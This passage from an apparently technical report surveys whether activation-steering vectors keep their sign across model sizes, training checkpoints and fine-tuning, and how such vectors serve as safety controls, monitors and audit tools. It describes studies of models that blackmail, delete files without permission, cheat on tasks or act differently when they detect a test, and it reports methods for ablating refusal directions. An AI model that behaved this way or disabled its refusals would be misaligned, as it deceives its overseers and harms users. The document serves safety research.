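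Kim and Han ran their main behavioural test on Mistral, using directions built from the other four model families. Raising the coefficient from −5 to +5 increased the refusal rate by 0.22 on one set of prompts, and by 0.43 and 0.46 on two others. Random directions had little effect. Responses for social bias did not shift consistently in either direction, but the same was true with Mistral's own vector.

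The evidence on model size is only geometric. Kim and Han placed eleven models in the shared space, including Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, directions for the same contrast clustered together at every size, though Gemma's were again separate. A reversed direction would normally land far from its group, so this is weak evidence against reversals. But t-SNE distorts distances, and Kim and Han did not steer the additional models in that comparison.

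### Truth directions that point opposite ways

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports the closest thing to a reversal with scale. Marks and Tegmark gave the Llama 2 models simple true and false statements and looked for the direction that separates the two. One set of statements had the form "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", and another replaced "larger" with "smaller". In the model with 7 billion parameters, the statements clustered by surface features, such as the word "eighty", and didn't separate by truth at all. In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the two sets. In the 70-billion model, they separated along a common direction.

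Depth had a similar effect within the 13-billion-parameter model. The truth direction for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and the truth direction for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features are involved. One is truth. The other is something like close association: Paris and France are associated whether the sentence affirms or denies that one is in the other. Let a be the strength of the truth feature and b the strength of the association feature. True and false statements then differ by (a, b) if they are affirmative and by (a, −b) if they are negated. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

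(a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

| Truth, a | Association, b | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.8 |

As truth becomes stronger relative to association, the directions go from nearly opposite to nearly aligned, although neither feature has turned round.

Later work supports this account. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes how to separate the features. The sum of the two directions gives general truth, and their difference gives the part that reverses under negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports three perpendicular directions in Llama 2, corresponding to whether a statement is true, whether it contains a negation, and whether it would be true without the negation.

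In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the change through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones, so it classified almost every true statement as false and almost every false one as true. A probe trained at the middle layers worked on both. At layer 7, the part that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and general truth for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. If these shares are proportional to b² and a², the formula gives a cosine of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

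This suggests how a real flip between sizes could arise. If a small model computes truth at a later relative depth than a large one, steering both at the same relative depth could intervene before the small model has computed truth but after the large one has. A truth vector built from affirmative statements might then have opposite effects on negated statements in the two models.

The sign of the vector's effect depends on how later layers read out the truth and association features. If they use only the truth feature, then g = (1, 0), and the affirmative vector (a, b) makes the model treat any statement as more true, with a slope of a, even where the two directions are nearly opposite. If later layers still have to work out truth from the association, the same vector makes the model treat a negated statement as less true, with a slope of −b. The probes can't distinguish these cases, and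 Poulis and colleagues did not study the models' outputs.

Marks and Tegmark steered models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the sign held between them. They shifted activations along each truth direction while the model judged whether statements about Spanish words were true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. The difference of means from the "larger than" statements scored 0.71 in the smaller model and 0.67 in the larger one for making false statements seem true. For making true statements seem false, it scored 0.79 and 1.01. Every other direction they tried also had a positive effect in both models.

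Adding the "smaller than" statements to the examples reduced the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26, but left it almost unchanged in the larger model, at 0.66. One plausible reason for the drop is that opposite directions partly cancel when averaged, but the effect did not change sign. The steering experiment left out the 7-billion-parameter model, and its Spanish statements contained neither comparisons nor negations, so it doesn't cover the inputs on which a reversal is most likely.

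### Not found, or not tested

None of these studies shows a clean polarity flip between sizes of one model family. Where researchers measured behaviour at several sizes, the main effects of their steering vectors either kept the intended sign or disappeared. This was true of refusal at the best layer in Llama 2, the average over 23 simple concepts in Pythia, truth judgements about Spanish words in two Llama 2 models, and harmfulness in Qwen2. These results are reasonable evidence that strong vectors rarely reverse with size, at least at the layers where they work best.

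Whether the sign holds between model sizes has hardly been tested for weak vectors and less favourable layers. None of these experiments gives a signed effect with an error bar for each concept at each size, at a layer chosen in advance. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reversals might turn up where steering is unreliable. Ordinary steering was much less reliable in Llama 3.2 1B than in the 3-billion-parameter model and worked as intended on only half of the prompts, so the average effect there could easily have either sign. Free-text behaviour across sizes and models above 70 billion parameters are also mostly untested.

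Billa's analysis took about two hours per model on a single graphics card, so repeating it on the smaller models would take little compute. Repeating it at fixed relative depths and publishing the effect for every concept, with its uncertainty, would show whether any of the 23 effects change sign between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia models have no safety training, so testing refusal would require a family of chat models.

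## Whether the sign holds between checkpoints

Checkpoints allow a more direct test than model sizes do, because an experimenter can usually add an old vector to a newer version of the model without a map between their activation spaces. Developers also often face this situation, since a model in use may go through several more rounds of training, and each could change what an old vector does.

### Character traits during pretraining

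Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A model in pretraining can't yet follow instructions, so they gave it a text to continue. The text described a character called Alex as, for example, malicious or kind, then began a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A judge scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended character. The steering vector was again a difference of means.

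Vectors built after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion of roughly 6 trillion tokens, already worked. Before that, the model wrote too incoherently or showed too little of the trait to supply examples, so the directions may have formed even earlier. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with those from the end of pretraining, but early vectors still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits. In OLMo-3, each vector stayed close to the one from the checkpoint before it, and the similarity to the final direction rose steadily, so the drift wasn't random. Random drift through 73 degrees would have reversed the effect about one time in six in the earlier example, where the vector had a cosine of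 0.05 with the readout gradient g. If only the part that an early vector shares with the final one steers the model, the early vector should have about 30% of the final one's effect at the same strength. This fits the finding that vectors from later checkpoints steered the chat model more strongly.

The survival of the sign is less surprising given that several quite different directions can have the same sign. For the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built vectors from dialogues and from short stories. The vectors from the three kinds of text had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised the evil score on all three kinds. The gains ranged from 3.7 to 25.5 points out of 100, and only the smallest could easily be due to chance.

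The stages after pretraining changed the size of the effects. When vectors were re-extracted at each stage, supervised fine-tuning weakened the impolite vector, probably because the example answers used in fine-tuning are polite, and strengthened the other three. DPO then weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors. When vectors were transferred from pretraining, most of the weakening also happened during DPO, and reinforcement learning added little.

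Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the stronger evil effect after supervised fine-tuning to vectors being easier to extract from chat models. That can't explain why the transferred vectors also gained strength, since they were extracted before the fine-tuning. The researchers chose new coefficients for the chat models, which may have contributed. Comparisons of strength between pretrained and chat models are therefore less reliable than comparisons of sign.

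### A flip that the evil score would hide

The evil trait is a poor test of whether the sign can reverse, because the unsteered model scored only between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100 for evil at the end of pretraining. A flipped vector could lower that score by no more than two points, so it would look like a vector that had stopped working.

Sycophancy scores have more room to fall. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested two kinds of control at five checkpoints: random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels. The controls lowered the sycophancy score in eight of ten cases, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points at the same strength. This is good evidence that the sycophancy vector kept its sign during pretraining. Because the controls usually lowered the score, a vector that no longer carried any information about sycophancy would probably look slightly reversed.

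The limit on the evil score matters most for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model on which the researchers repeated the study. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 1.4% of pretraining, and all the traits they tested were steerable by then or soon after. Most of the early vectors also worked in the chat version, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it.

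The dose was lower in the Apertus chat model than in OLMo-3's, with the evil vector moving activations by 30% of their typical length instead of 55%. However, evil vectors from the end of pretraining worked in Apertus at that lower dose, so the older ones differed in some way. They may have become too weak, or they may have flipped in a way the score could not show. Subtracting them would distinguish these cases, because subtracting a flipped vector should make the chat model more evil.

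Moskvoretskii and colleagues were not looking for reversals, and say their analysis concentrates on cases where steering had a positive effect. They fixed one layer for each trait and chose coefficients that kept the text coherent. Their results show that the intended effect can last through training at a suitable layer and strength, but provide much weaker evidence about other layers.

### When emotions become steerable

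In an earlier study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) found that steerability began much later. They steered checkpoints of the Crystal model towards six emotions, after briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint on dialogues so that it could answer questions. An anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which gave unclear results even at the end of training. The model could write angrily when prompted well before the anger vector worked.

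Differences in method may explain much of the gap between 0.22% and 68%. She et al. used the first principal component of the differences between paired examples. This component captures anger only when anger is the main source of variation in those differences, whereas a difference of means can pick up a weaker signal. They found that the first component accounted for a growing share of the variation as training went on, so the late start may partly reflect when their method began to work. They also used the same scaling factor, 40, at every checkpoint, whereas Moskvoretskii et al. had to rescale their vectors because the length of OLMo-3's activations varied a lot, especially early in pretraining. The models and behaviours also differ.

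The same study comes closest to showing a reversal during pretraining. She and colleagues built vectors from the difference between correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and tested them on four sets of science and reading questions. Adding the vectors lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

A real change of sign is only one possible explanation. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so at an early checkpoint, where the component mostly reflects noise, it may have pointed towards the wrong answers. Adding a vector of fixed size may also have damaged the early model but not the later one. These explanations predict different accuracies. The questions have four options, so damage should move accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, while a vector that pointed towards wrong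 answers could reduce it well below that. She and colleagues conclude only that the later checkpoints are steerable.

The direction of an emotion vector also changed abruptly around the checkpoint where steering began to work. In OLMo-3, by contrast, neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout. A principal component should change direction abruptly when the concept starts to account for more variance than some other factor, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed how it represents the emotion.

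### A vector that gained an effect without turning

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered OLMo-2-32B with vectors for valence (how good or bad a state is) at four stages of its training. At each stage, they used both the final model's vector and one re-extracted at that stage. They built each vector from 224 short first-person passages about contentment, relief and other good states, and 224 about dread, frustration and other bad ones. They took the difference between the two sets' mean activations, then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most.

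The researchers measured the vector's effect on a choice between two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model wrote six short passages about being in each zone, and the vector was active only while the model dealt with one of the zones. The researchers then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. They measured the effect as the log-odds of the steered zone over the other.

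Steering could affect this choice in two ways. It changed the passages, which were still in the model's context when it chose, and it changed the cache of intermediate results that the model reuses for earlier tokens. To separate the two, Berg and Kaiser ran the same text through the model again without steering. Any remaining preference had to come from the words, and the rest of the original effect came from the cache. In one session with the final model, in which the text was the same with and without steering, a positive push raised the log-odds of the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53, which is a rise in probability from 86% to 97%.

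For the comparison between stages, the final model wrote the passages, and each of the four versions then processed the same text. The slopes in this table are for the effect through the cache:

| Checkpoint | Slope of the choice against the coefficient | Cosine of its own vector with the final model's |
|---|---|---|
| Base (after pretraining) | Nearly zero | 0.995 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Small, but larger than in the base model | 0.9998 |
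| After DPO | Positive, close to its final size | 0.99997 |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | Positive | 1 |

The slight drop after DPO was not statistically significant. The effect through the words followed the same pattern. So the vector gained an effect during training, mostly at the DPO stage, but the effect didn't change from clearly negative to clearly positive.

Berg and Kaiser got essentially the same results whether they used the final model's vector at every stage or re-extracted one from each version. The re-extracted vector turned by only about one degree between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the change must lie in the readout, which is the case of a fixed v and a changed g. The cosines between the vectors did not reveal this change.

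The base model may simply have been bad at the task. It had no training in conversation and hardly responded to the emotional tone of the text it was given. A test with an easy factual choice would show whether it understood the question. This objection is weaker for the step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO, since the model could already follow instructions by then. Berg and Kaiser suggest that DPO teaches the model to associate positive states with preferred answers.

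DPO strengthened this vector's effect in OLMo-2 but weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors in OLMo-3, so later training does not always make steering weaker.

The wording of the question also affected the sign. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model wanted to avoid, the slope reversed in every model that had shown an effect. A valence vector should produce this reversal, because a model that likes a zone should not name it as the one to avoid. The reversal also rules out the simpler explanation that steering makes the model more likely to name the steered zone. But if an experimenter asked one question at an old checkpoint and the other at a new one, the result would look like a polarity flip.

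### Features whose effects changed

Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview contains the most direct statement that steering effects change during training. Anthropic took sessions in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and let both the pretrained model and the final version continue. The final version cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the pretrained model, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or act destructively.

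The researchers then tried to explain these changes with individual features from a sparse autoencoder. If each feature's effect on behaviour stayed the same, a bad action should become more common because features that promote it became more active or features that prevent it became less active. This explanation failed, partly because the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. The researchers also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and how much its activity had changed.

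Anthropic doesn't say how many features' effects changed, or whether any reversed instead of growing or shrinking. The result could also depend on steering strength. Some features in this model make a forbidden action more likely when steered weakly and trigger a refusal when steered strongly. If training lowered the strength at which refusals begin, an experimenter who always used the same coefficient could see the effect turn negative, even though the effect of very weak steering kept its sign.

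This evidence still deserves weight because it covers individual features in a very capable model, while the studies of OLMo and Apertus tested a few broad traits. A broad trait probably draws on many features, so some of their effects could reverse during training without changing the sign of their combined effect.

### Calm in two Claude models

As described at the start of the report, a calm vector reduced blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while peaceful and relaxed vectors increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. The details of the Mythos Preview experiment suggest an explanation other than a reversal between models.

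Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. It cut each session off just before that step and sampled new continuations while steering the model. Steering with the peaceful and relaxed vectors made the model stop to think less often before acting and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did vectors for being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist. Thinking first generally made a destructive action less likely, apparently because the model then noticed the risk.

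Sessions without steering fit this pattern. In otherwise similar sessions, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before pauses for thought, while vectors for negative emotions and careful traits were less active. Each published steering effect is the difference between the results of adding a vector and subtracting it, so it shows which way the behaviour changes but not how much of the difference comes from adding or subtracting.

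A vector that always reduces deliberation could have opposite effects on two behaviours in the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model thinks first half of the time, and that adding a calm vector lowers this to a fifth. Suppose also that thinking makes a destructive action less likely but makes blackmail more likely, because blackmail takes some planning:

| | Destructive action | Blackmail |
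|---|---|---|
| Probability if the model acts at once | 40% | 5% |
| Probability if it thinks first | 10% | 30% |
| Overall, without steering | 25% | 17.5% |
| Overall, with the calm vector | 34% | 10% |

Here the calm vector increases one behaviour and reduces the other in the same model, so the choice of behaviour could produce the contrast without a polarity flip. This explanation is unproven for the Sonnet result, where calm may have worked in some other way, such as by making the model less desperate. Testing the same vectors on both behaviours in one model would show whether the choice of behaviour produces the contrast.

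The example also suggests how training could cause a real flip. If further training made deliberation lead the model to justify risky actions instead of avoiding them, a calm vector would still reduce deliberation, but this would begin to reduce risky actions.

### Steering built into the weights

A behaviour can also return after training while the steering that suppressed it remains in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained the models further. They didn't add a fixed vector. They edited the matrices W that write to the residual stream:

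W′ = W − a d(dᵀW)

where d is a direction of length 1 and a is the fraction of it to remove. If d is (1, 0) and a is 1, a matrix that would have written (4, 1) now writes (0, 1). With d as the refusal direction, this edit made the models refuse less. In a separate experiment, Glass and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus and used a direction for brevity, which made the answers shorter.

For the further training, they used supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of questions and answers, in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

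| Model | Original | Edited | Original, then fine-tuned | Edited, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Glass and colleagues compare the last column with the first. By that measure, the edit lost 69% of its effect on average, and all of it in SOLAR. The third column is a better reference for the sign of the effect, because it shows what the same fine-tuning does to a model without the edit. Compared with that column, the edited models still refused less in all five cases, by 12 to 51 percentage points. The average effect fell from 84 points to 33, but even the smallest gap, in Qwen3, is about three standard errors, so the effect kept its sign.

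Reinforcement learning from human feedback hardly affected the edit, and the average refusal rate after it was 0.07. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally affects edits less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two used different data and settings. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only the answers a model produces, and the edited models produced few refusals. The brevity edit mostly lasted through supervised fine-tuning. It had cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average after fine-tuning was 69, although SOLAR's answers returned to their original length.

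The fine-tuning undid at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, and 0.09% on average, so the refusals must have returned by some means other than restoring the deleted weights. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but those changes were nearly perpendicular to the pattern that the edit had removed, with an average cosine of 0.07.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a harmful request produces the activation (4, 1), and that the later layers compute refusal with the readout g = (1, 0), which gives a score of 4. The edit reduces the activation to (0, 1) and the score to 0. Fine-tuning could then bring refusal back to a score of 3 with any of these readouts:

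| Readout after fine-tuning | Refusal score | Effect of adding d = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3 | +1 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 |

In all three cases, the edit is intact and the model refuses equally often, but the old refusal direction still works in the first case, does nothing in the second and has the opposite effect in the third. Glass and colleagues suspect that the direction loses its control over refusal, as in the second case, but they didn't test this by steering the fine-tuned models again. A simple test would be to add d to those models at a few strengths.

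### Redirecting a pathway that already exists

Some fine-tuning seems to redirect an existing pathway. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report whether their activations contained an added steering vector and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it had not seen in training.

Adding vectors for different concepts at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B produced changes that gradually turned towards one shared direction in the later layers. Their cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at the last layer. A linear map plus a constant predicted the final change from the original vector, with a cosine of 0.83 on new concepts.

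When Fonseca Rivera and Africa switched the fine-tuning off, a map of the same kind predicted the final change almost as well, with a cosine of 0.79. The original model was therefore already transforming added vectors in a regular way. But adding the change predicted for the original model to the fine-tuned model didn't make it report a vector. They conclude that the training redirected an existing pathway towards the new task instead of building another. In principle, redirection could flip a vector's effect on some other behaviour, because the same added vector would produce a different change in the last layers.

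They found no such flip when they steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. They re-extracted the vectors from each version of each model and matched their lengths. In all five models, steering produced the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Part of this rise comes from the fine-tuned models writing more coherently. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and so could state the wrong answer. The measure may also share the weakness of the evil score, if an unsteered model seldom gives that particular wrong answer.

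## Fixed directions as safety controls

The simplest way to use a steering vector as a safeguard is to build a direction for honesty or refusal, test it once, and then add it with the same coefficient whenever the model runs. This takes no retraining, and the model can't learn to work around the vector unless somebody trains it with the vector in place. The usual first test, described in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, is to add the vector and check that a trait such as sycophancy becomes stronger.

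The argument that such a vector will keep a deployed model safe has six premises:

1. The direction detects the concept.
2. Adding it promotes the concept on average.
3. It does so on the inputs that matter for safety.
4. It does so at the strength the developer uses.
5. It still does so after the developer updates the model.
6. It doesn't push other safety behaviours the wrong way.

If the six premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. They are probably not independent, because a vector with a strong average effect also tends to work on more inputs. Still, a good result on one premise does not remove the need to test the others.

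### From detection to a lasting effect

The evidence is strongest for detection. Directions with a high AUC are easy to find in every model family tested, but some of them fail completely as controls.

When researchers steer a whole layer, the average effect usually has the intended sign, but they still have to check each vector. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A vector passed their check if it clearly strengthened its own behaviour on at least one of six kinds of prompt and clearly weakened it on none. In the two Gemma models 52 of the 67 behaviours passed, and in Qwen 47 did. Most of the others may have had no clear effect rather than a reversed one. The sign is much less reliable for single attention heads, since nearly half of the strong,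 steady heads in Gemma 3 12B had the opposite of the intended effect.

Many multiple-choice questions were anti-steerable even for vectors that worked on average, and nobody has a comparable count for free text, which is the input that matters for a safety control. An average is also the wrong measure for a safeguard against attackers, because they choose their own prompts. If a vector fails on 5% of prompts, an attacker who tries 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of finding a failure.

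Strength is easier to control because the developer sets it. For each vector, Ong and colleagues first found the range of coefficients that left the text intact. Within that range, a straight line described the response fairly well. It failed a statistical test in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but a curve fit only slightly better. The dose reversals described earlier show that a developer can't assume a straight-line response for every vector or outside the tested range. The developer also can't copy a usable range from another model. On a scale meant to make strengths comparable between layers, the narrowest usable range in Qwen (±0.3) was five times as wide as the widest in Gemma 3 4B (±0.06).

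Whether the effect survives an update depends on the vector and the training. Vectors for broad traits mostly kept their sign through the training of OLMo-3, but Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A developer therefore has good reason to expect a strong vector to keep its sign, but should still check that it does.

### Side effects between behaviours

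A steering vector can strengthen the behaviour it targets and still weaken another safeguard. Ong and colleagues measured this by steering towards each of 67 behaviours, from concision and initiative to the detection of harmful intent, and scoring the answers for all 67. The 96 test prompts included vague requests such as "Book me a flight.", coding problems, angry complaints and questions on the border of what a model should answer. For each prompt, they sampled four answers at each of five steering coefficients. A judge model rated nearly all the behaviours from 1 to 4, and they used the slope of a line through the ratings as the measure of the effect.

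Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over a vector's full range of coefficients. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient, so general disturbance can't account for the side effects. Some were large, such as the 1.09-point increase in initiative from a vector for clear policy explanations in Gemma 3 4B.

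Some vectors make answers longer, with more examples and explanation, and others make them terse. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the measured effects. It accounts for less of the effect on four core safety behaviours in the Gemma models (41% and 43%), so a developer who monitored only answer length could easily miss a change in safety.

The ratings should be read with some caution. A second judge model from another family ranked the answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, agreement with the judge met the standard set in advance for only four, including detection of harmful intent.

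The side effects often depended on which of two behaviours was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested these pairs by requiring each effect to be clear on its own. All 39 passed in Gemma 3 4B, as did 89 of the 90 they could retest in Gemma 3 12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen, so noise is unlikely to explain the opposite signs.

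These are not polarity flips, because each vector keeps one sign for each behaviour. They arise naturally if every behaviour has its own readout. Suppose that behaviour A has the vector (2, 1) and the readout (1, −1), while B has the vector (1, 2) and the readout (0, 1). The slopes are:

| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding A's vector | +1 | +1 |
| Adding B's vector | −1 | +2 |

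Each vector promotes its own behaviour. A's vector also promotes B, but B's vector suppresses A, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict both of these side effects. In the real models, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%.

### Checking a vector against the refusal direction

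A developer might try to catch the most dangerous side effects by comparing each new vector with the model's refusal direction, flagging vectors that point away from it and passing those nearly perpendicular to it.

Ong and colleagues found that this check doesn't work. The correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24 in three versions of the analysis. All three used 26 vectors from Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of their models. With so few vectors, the 95% interval around 0.24 runs from about −0.16 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

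Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using CAA vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, some plain and some with simple wording designed to get round the model's refusals. Steering raised the share of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others, though the changes were usually below 15 points for plain requests.

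The names of the traits were again a poor guide to a vector's effect on safety. Sycophancy and openness vectors generally made unsafe answers more common, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them rarer. Similarity to the refusal direction predicted the change far better. In five of the six models, its correlation with the effect on unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors closer to refusal tended to make the model safer. Li and colleagues also found that the effects on safety shrank when they removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations are.

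Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found no relationship only in Qwen2.5-3B, their smallest model, and Ong and colleagues got their negative result in a model with 4 billion parameters. The two groups also measured refusal under different conditions. Ong and colleagues had a judge rate refusal across mostly harmless requests, where it has little room to change, while Li and colleagues found their strongest correlations under attacks that had already weakened refusal. Those correlations also rest on few vectors. The reported p-value for Qwen2.5-3B corresponds to about nine vectors, so one or two unusual traits could have shaped the result in every model.

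The two studies give developers reason to be suspicious of a vector that points clearly against refusal. A near-zero similarity to the refusal direction doesn't show that a vector is safe, since even a small component along a sensitive direction can matter when the coefficient is large.

### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from unsteered text. For each behaviour they fitted a probe r a few layers after the steered one. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for adding the vector v is

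(Wv)·r

W estimates how the layers in between change the push, and r estimates how much of the target behaviour the result contains. The forecast for A on B can differ in sign from the forecast for B on A, whereas a cosine is the same in both directions. The forecast needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model, while measuring all the effects took about 128,000 steered answers.

Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got 68% to 78% of the signs right, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, plain cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and a matched comparison found no significant difference between the two methods in any of the three models. When an effect was in the top tenth both as predicted and as measured, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time, but these cases made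 up only about a fifth of the large effects. Like the spoof score for attention heads, the method can suggest what to test first but can't replace the test.

### Monitors need only the first premise

A monitor uses a direction to score activations without changing them, so it only has to detect the concept. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such probes for reward hacking, where a model earns credit for a task by cheating. The paper reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and the probes detect it in real time.

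A probe used as a monitor still has to work on the inputs it will see, and the developer has to check it again after every update. This check is easy because it takes only labelled texts and one pass through the model for each, with no generated answers to judge, and a reversed probe is obvious from its AUC. A monitor that misses a lie also doesn't make the model less honest, whereas steering with an honesty vector that has the wrong sign makes it lie more.

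False alarms are the more common problem for a monitor. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, and a monitor catches 95% of those while flagging 1% of honest answers. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A developer can send flagged answers to a slower and more careful check. If the alarm switches on a steering vector instead, the safeguard depends on all six premises again.

The best direction for detecting harmful text is not necessarily the best one for steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons from the feed-forward layers of open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector can be used for steering. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but they steered about as well as trained methods. A developer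 who chose directions by detection AUC alone would have missed some good controls.

### Suppressing the awareness of a test

Auditors at Anthropic also use steering to make safety tests more informative. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, so the auditors subtract vectors that represent this detection, called evaluation awareness, and run the tests again.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how auditors suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become more aware of evaluations during post-training. They used sparse autoencoder features, and vectors from pairs of sentences that called a scenario either real or fictional, to make the model mention tests less often. Suppressing the awareness sometimes also made misaligned responses more common. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* reports that the largest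 increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic repeated the method on Claude Mythos Preview, with random vectors for comparison, and saw moderately more misaligned behaviour.

These results bear on the safety case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in the company's models. The argument rests partly on the alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

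A vector has to meet fewer requirements in an audit than in permanent control. The auditors can re-extract it for each model, so it doesn't have to keep working after an update, and it has to work only on the tests they run. But side effects matter even more in an audit, because if the vector also weakens refusal directly, subtracting or adding it will change misaligned behaviour whether or not the model had recognised the test.

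According to gentic.news, a team at the UK AI Security Institute replicated the Opus 4.6 method on a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail, and found that control vectors changed behaviour just as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. The team steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had, and used tests of mathematics and tool use to check that the model still functioned. A rise in blackmail under steering is therefore weak evidence about evaluation awareness unless it clearly exceeds the rise under a good set of control vectors.

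### What a flip would do to an audit

If an evaluation-awareness vector had the wrong sign, subtracting it would make the model more suspicious of the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 60% of tests without steering:

| Result of subtracting the vector | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour measured |
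|---|---|---|
| Awareness falls, as intended | 20% | 8.4% |
| Nothing changes | 60% | 5.2% |
| Awareness rises, because the vector has flipped | 90% | 2.8% |

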